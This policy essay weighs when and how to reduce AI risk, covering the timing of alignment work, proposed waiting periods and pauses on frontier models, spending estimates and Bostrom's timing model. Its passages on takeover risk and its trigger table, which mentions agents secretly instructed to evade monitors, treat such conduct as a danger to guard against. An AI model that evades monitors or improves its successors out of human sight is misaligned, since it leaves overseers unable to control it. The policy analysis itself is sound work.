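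His advice was to build up the field first and do most of the technical work in later decades. That advice relied on surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. His reasoning still holds, but it now leads to different advice. The work needed becomes clearer as the danger gets closer, and recruits who need ten years to become useful are worth much less to someone who expects human-level AI in five.

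*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds an argument that makes early work more attractive even when early AI is unlikely. Suppose solving the problem might take 10 units of effort, or 100, or 1,000, and nobody can say which is more likely. Then going from 10 units to 100 adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes a tenth of the extra work. The chance of success thus grows with the logarithm of total effort x, and the value of a small addition is proportional to 1/x.

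If AI comes soon, there will be less time to work on alignment, so total effort will be lower and each addition to it will matter more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes soon, and the world puts in one unit of effort if it does and ten if it comes late. A small addition aimed at early AI is then worth 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, which is two and a half times the value of one aimed at late AI (0.8 / 10 = 0.08), even though early AI is less likely.

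The result is fairly sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of work aimed at early AI | Value of work aimed at late AI |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The chance of early AI is 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| The world puts in only three units if AI comes late | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Returns diminish more slowly, so that an addition is worth 1/√x | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Returns don't diminish at all | 0.20 | 0.80 |

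If early AI has one unit of work and later AI has ten, and returns are logarithmic, early AI gets priority only if its chance is above one in eleven, or about 9%. This result no longer holds if work does no good below some threshold. If that threshold is five units, a little more work on early AI is wasted, because the total would still be far too small.

Cotton-Barratt's full formula has one more term, for how well today's work fits the systems that arrive:

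value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total late effort / total early effort)

The median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for effort, which multiply to 3.3. Multiplying the lowest individual answers gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. "Soon" meant by 2035, which was then twenty years away.

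The formula assumes that work done today has no influence on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which all past work attracts more work, so a 1% boost now leaves the total 1% higher permanently. In this model, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The medians gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Neither model gives a reason to ignore early AI or to work on nothing else.

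Saving money for later has risks that these models leave out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. One of the two philanthropic funders it names as having to decide when to spend was the FTX Foundation, whose money was lost when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

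AI has also changed how nearsightedness affects the timing of work, in a way that Ord only touched on when he wrote that later researchers might have better tools. Agents now improve training methods for well-defined alignment failures within days. If agents will soon do a year's worth of some kinds of research in a week, people gain little by spending 2027 doing that research themselves. They gain more from preparing what the agents will need before they start, such as good measures of success, and from work that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as passing a law.

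### Small chances and vast losses

Critics often say that any argument of this form proves too much. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think this is wildly unlikely, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make the expected loss exceed the contents of your wallet. Etzioni has criticized worry about AI in a similar way, using the older example of Pascal's Wager.

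The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI case are not tiny. People who work on the problem mostly give figures of 1% to 10% or more, and governments take much smaller chances seriously. The Netherlands, for example, designed the sea defences of its most populous provinces to withstand a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years.

That reply is incomplete because the relevant figure is the chance that acting makes a difference, which was 0.4% in the worked example. For a single $1 million grant within a $10 billion programme, that chance would be about four in ten million. But the benefit shrinks in proportion to the cost, so a funder who accepts the whole programme can't reject each grant in it merely because it does so little.

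A better safeguard is to check whether the conclusion holds for an ordinary value of L. The example used such a value, $100 trillion, and the expected benefit of a $10 billion programme was forty times its cost. If R were a ten-thousandth of a point instead of two points, the same programme would not be worth its cost unless L were far larger. An advocate who then raises L by counting trillions of future people is doing what the mugger does.

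The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism of such totals in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), arguing that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple model, suppose each century of human survival is worth v and every future century carries the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth v / r. If r is 1%, that is 100 centuries' worth, and cutting this century's risk by two points is worth two centuries. If r is 20%, survival is worth only five centuries, and the same cut is worth a tenth of one. The cut is worth less when r is higher because humanity would be likely to go extinct sooner afterward.

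Advocates can answer that the danger may be temporary. If risk falls to 0.1% a century once people have learned to live with advanced AI, the two-point cut in risk is worth 20 centuries. Thorstad doubts there are good grounds for expecting such a fall. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the same model to risks that change over time, to find out when reducing them should be a global priority.

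The rule for starting now does not depend on settling this question. A loss of $100 trillion leaves out future generations entirely, and it is low even for people alive today, since it comes to $12,500 for each of eight billion people. Thorstad's criticism weakens the claim that reducing AI risk is overwhelmingly more important than everything else, but not the claim that it deserves funding.

### The wrong systems or the wrong years

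Early work may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. For example, Yudkowsky's essay says that one of the problems people were struggling with in 2017 was how to get a reinforcement learner to identify a utility function over parts of a model of its environment. That was a natural worry in the year after AlphaGo, but it is a less obvious one for language models, because developers can describe a goal to them in plain words.

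The objection is strong against research for machines that are decades away, as Ord's factor of ten allows, but weaker against work meant for AI that arrives within a few years. Such AI will probably resemble today's models, and those are the cases that P counts. Early work can also be useful through the people who do it. Yudkowsky cites a 2016 paper on practical safety problems by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. They brought an interest in safety into Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also helped to make those companies formidable, so whether R was positive in their case is disputable.

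A newer objection is that work should start now, but it is an open question which years it should aim at. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, defines leverage as the difference that work makes if a given timeline turns out to be right. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give people more time to gather resources and understand the problem. They also probably mean a slower takeoff, which gives institutions more warning. But early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover.

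Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people prevented a takeover, which most discussions leave out. Two of its researchers separately estimated that this future would be 29% and 54% more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because they thought a sudden takeoff was more likely to leave a handful of people in control. Their estimates fell again for automation by 2045, because they expected authoritarian governments to gain influence. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

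Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject may well meet that condition. It advises funders to aim nearer to 2035, because 2027 is too soon to hire and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars well. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, it leans towards even longer timelines. These figures are very rough, and its researchers say they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

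The prospect of having more money later is, by itself, a weaker reason for a funder to wait than it looks. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources two to six times between 2027 and 2035. But if returns are logarithmic, the value of a contribution is roughly proportional to its share of the total effort. If a funder's money grew sixfold while the whole field grew tenfold, giving later would achieve only 60% as much as giving now.

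Much of the work aimed at later years has to begin early. Founding a research field or an organisation takes years, and Forethought notes that people can't always put off such work without losing something. Ord once decided that there was no time to write another book about these risks, and now thinks that was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It keeps less for people who expect AI sooner. The earlier mixture of scenarios, with the weights that favoured acceleration, gave a 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2031. Someone who holds that view should start a five-year project only if it would otherwise be nearly three times as valuable as the best quick one.

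## Choosing what to do now and counting its cost

Someone who agrees that work should start now still has to decide what work to do. The case for urgency supports a research grant much more directly than it supports a ban on new models, and the proposals differ enormously in cost. The table gives rough judgments about the main kinds of measure, ordered from least to most costly for society as a whole.

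| Measure | Main cost | Time to prepare | If dangerous AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Paperwork and some lost trade secrets | As long as it takes to pass a law | Still useful, because better records improve every later decision |
| More alignment research | Money and skilled people | Years to train people, days to reassign AI agents | Some results go out of date, but the trained people remain |
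| Better security and testing | Money and slower work inside AI companies | Months to about two years | Still useful, because theft and reckless agents are already problems |
| Agreed limits on the pace | AI's benefits arrive months later | Long, because rivals must agree on a measure and on checks | Cheap if the limits apply only to much stronger models |
| A pause | AI's benefits arrive later, perhaps by years | Very long if it needs a treaty | Mostly a loss |

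The first three are worth starting under almost any forecast, while the last two are worth starting only if there is a fairly high chance that dangerous AI is near. But preparing to slow down is much cheaper than slowing down, and a government can pay for the preparation while still undecided about the rest.

### The live proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the letter's central sentence, quoted in Reece (2026), the signatories say that society "may need the option to buy time". OpenAI replied that AI might one day speed up development so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) argues that companies and governments have to prepare for this in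 advance, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

In November Anthropic's chief executive proposed actual limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
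2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency can lengthen it.
5. The government can block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

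The fourth part is meant to stop AI from building its successors without people understanding what it does. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has also taken two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

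A waiting period needs a clear starting point, or companies will argue about when a model was finished. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting the wait when the developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the company may use that version only for testing and further training. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to fight a harmful model that is already loose. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

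Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, the measure of how well a base model predicts text, as the shared metric.

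Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number, companies already calculate it, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also objected that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the time finding better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that among open models with equally good pretraining, ability still rose at about half the usual rate, so a limit on perplexity alone might halve the pace of progress but wouldn't stop it. Companies would also need a common hidden text to measure perplexity on, because each now uses its own.

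The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that it would be hard to get all the frontier developers to agree.

The AI Futures Project asks for much more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to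 slow China down.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much alignment work remains. Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and hardly mentions international agreement as a condition. Lifland thinks that would take many years. The United States can fit six more months of alignment work within its lead over China, but only a treaty can provide ten years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it, but the pessimistic view is no better supported by measurement.

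### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks with help from its existing models. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use better methods than it had in November, so it makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly low, but even a 10-day postponement would change little.

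The effect on the world may be smaller still. The first dangerous system arrives when the fastest developer builds it, so a delay at one company changes that date only if the company would have been first. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays alone therefore gives up part of its position without gaining the world much time. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it does little to support criticism of Anthropic's delay, because the delay's main purpose was not to postpone AI. If the company uses the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worthwhile even if AI arrives on the same day.

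Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model.

| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Superhuman AI researcher arrives later by | Top-expert-dominating AI arrives later by | Superintelligence arrives later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates in the last column come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others come from Lifland. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

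Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They also point out that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in his September essay. They find that each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would need a wait of about six months, and the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project has floated would add about a year and a half. But each day of a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days, so longer waits appear to add less delay per day, and both estimates are probably optimistic.

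The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day version far too weak. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and he still wants the driver to stop. The comparison is fair about the size of the effect, but it leaves out other developers. If they keep going, one company that stops may prevent very little, which is why Amodei prefers rules that bind everyone.

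### How much is worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies to AI the method governments use to decide how much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of one life when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

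But money rarely removes a whole risk, so the next step is to allow for how well the spending works:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here, s is the share of income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones suggests that 0.01 is plausible. The risk is 1%, and the value of life is 180 years of average consumption, so s = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

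Jones then builds a fuller model. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk that comes after ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different settings. The best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33% of the runs because the risk was small or the spending did little good.

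These larger figures fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over the ten years. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model apparently counts ten years of spending as one year's when comparing it with the value of life. With the full cost counted, the first dollar spent at the baseline settings buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8% figure has the same problem, and correcting it gives about 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion for the United States.

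There is still a case for spending after the correction, but the result depends much more on the inputs. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline settings, recommended spending under the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. The survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years, so 5% may be too high for this purpose.

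Valuing lives directly is more useful than the model for judging a programme of ordinary size. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 340,000. If the loss were valued at $100 trillion instead, the programme would have to lower that chance by one in 10,000, which is harder. Nobody has shown that any particular programme achieves either reduction.

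In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari accepts that the question is worth asking but doubts the model's inputs. Lashkari calls the risk more speculative than a pandemic and asks what the money would buy. Most of the measures experts propose also affect how fast AI develops, so they cost more than the budgeted sum. Lashkari suggests climate change as a comparison and puts current US spending on it at 0.6–1.2%. The model also doesn't account for learning, although in practice governments would adjust their spending as evidence came in.

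None of this requires concern for people who aren't born yet, which Shulman and Thornley consider an advantage in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, and that a democratic government can't use the argument from future generations as a guide because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

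### The lives that a delay could cost

The same concern for people alive today can be a reason to develop AI faster. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Amodei, who is calling for a slowdown, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument in its most extreme form. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, a person alive today can expect about 40 more years of life. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone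 at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The figure compares launching now only with never launching, so it is not a recommendation. It also assumes that superintelligence would add 1,360 years of life. If it added 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it.

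The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch, and safety work gradually reduces the risk. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay is worth it when that year's work cuts the risk by about two percentage points. The table applies this reasoning to other cases, using his lifespans and weighting future and present years equally.

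| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its value a year | By 10% a year | By half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

In the first column, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. At a 50% risk, the wait is shorter in the last column than in the middle one because safety work makes the system acceptable sooner. Someone who thinks the risk is high but safety research is progressing well should therefore want a delay of years, even on Bostrom's terms.

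His constant death rate also overstates the harm of waiting over the next few years. It implies that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day the real figure is about 62 million people, or roughly 0.8%. With 40 years left on average, most people will die decades from now rather than face the same chance of death every year. At the real rate, when the risk is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by about half a percentage point.

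Counting future generations would justify a much longer delay, because they don't benefit from a launch being early enough to help people alive today but would lose everything if it went wrong. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out and plans to treat them separately. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's earlier model of the trade-off between economic growth and extinction risk. Allowing for a pause, and for growth that doesn't come from advanced AI, weakened the case for accepting a high risk. Medicine can also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would favour a much longer wait.

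Bostrom's strongest policy claim is that, in many of his scenarios, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system. In a version with safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing. His argument is a serious objection to using up political support on an early pause. But it assumes that the developer can keep the finished system contained and secret while its rivals catch up, and that its leaders will delay the launch if the system fails a test. The break-ins of 2026 make the first assumption doubtful. The AI Futures Project would add that a company whose AI has begun improving itself may find it hard to tell when to pause.

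### Rivals, capture and missed dates

A slowdown that binds only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up about a third to four-fifths of that lead. If the US paused for a year and China did not, the US would probably lose all of it.

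Supporters of pacing have a good answer to the worry about China when the wait is short, because a short wait fits within the US lead and leaves time to negotiate. They also argue that a lead matters little if China can steal the model. A long pause would require China's agreement and a way to verify its compliance. Amodei's September plan combined international coordination on safety with continued export controls, and the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. This is still far from a treaty, but a government that wants the option of a treaty has to develop ways to verify it years in advance.

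Another objection is that the largest companies are writing rules that suit them. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is stronger against mandatory tests and resident evaluators, which cost a company with billions in revenue very little but which a start-up might struggle to afford. It is weaker against a limit on the most capable models, which holds back the leader while followers catch up. A legislature can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting all models well below the frontier and paying for the tests from a levy on the largest developers.

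Officials might also use government power over releases to punish companies they dislike. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent this. Lifland expects disputed judgments in any case because risk assessment is still crude, but prefers them to letting companies weigh public risks against their own profits.

Advocates also risk their credibility. If they say that AI will be out of control by 2028 and it isn't, voters may ignore a better-founded warning in 2032. They can reduce this risk by giving probabilities and by tying measures to models' capabilities rather than to a date. A waiting period that applies only to much more capable models imposes almost no burden in a year when nobody builds one, so its supporters would not have to explain a damaging false alarm. But if a general pause were imposed and AI turned out to be decades away, people would remember the losses the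 pause had caused.

### Resilience as an alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks from AI, whatever form they take. For example, governments would strengthen cyberdefences, protect critical infrastructure and collect better evidence about how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone exposed if one of the few protected systems fails.

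Resilience pays off on almost any timeline. Stronger hospital computer systems are useful against criminals even if AI stops improving tomorrow. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty alone, recommending plans that people can change quickly and that can withstand surprises. They also separate measures by what should prompt them. Help for workers, for instance, can follow losses in the labour market, while security measures have to respond to what new models can do.

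Resilience works only if society survives the shock and can learn from it. That is a reasonable assumption for a cyberattack or a wave of fraud, but not for losing control of systems that nobody can stop. People who expect AI failures to be recoverable should spend nearly everything on resilience. Anyone who sees even a few per cent chance of an irreversible failure has reason to fund prevention too. The two policies overlap a good deal, since both include security, independent testing and incident reports.

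### When to change course

A government that starts with research, security, testing, disclosure and a 60-day waiting period would be making a moderate bet. It should decide in advance which results would lead it to do more or less, because companies and campaigners will dispute each one once money depends on it. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a legislature might reasonably choose others.

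| Observation | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| Outside assessors find that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at two leading companies | Lengthen the wait to six months or more |
| AI chooses most of the experiments at a leading company | Cap the computing power that AI may use for AI research, and prepare an industry-wide pause |
| Agents with secret instructions to evade the monitors succeed in more than one run in a hundred | Stop internal use of that model, except for safety tests, until the monitors improve |
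| A foreign state steals the weights of a frontier model | Pause work on stronger models until outsiders confirm that the company has fixed its security |
| China accepts limits that both sides can check | Replace national limits with a longer joint slowdown |
| AI's contribution to the pace stays below 1.2 times for a year | End the waiting period, but keep testing and disclosure |
| Monitors catch almost every evasive agent in two successive generations of models | Shorten the wait |
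| The time horizon takes more than a year to double, for two years in a row | Return to steady funding for research and resilience |

Most of these observations need data that only the companies have. Sarma and colleagues call the share of AI research done by AI the most relevant warning sign of rapid gains, but they expect individual companies to be reluctant to report it while their rivals don't. A disclosure law would solve that problem, which is a good reason to pass one first. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

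The rules for tightening limits on AI can differ from the rules for loosening them. If a limit comes six months late, the harm may be permanent, whereas a limit that lasts six months too long loses six months of benefits, including some lives that AI would have saved. A law could therefore tighten the limits automatically when assessors report that a model has crossed a threshold, and end all of them after two years unless the legislature renews them.
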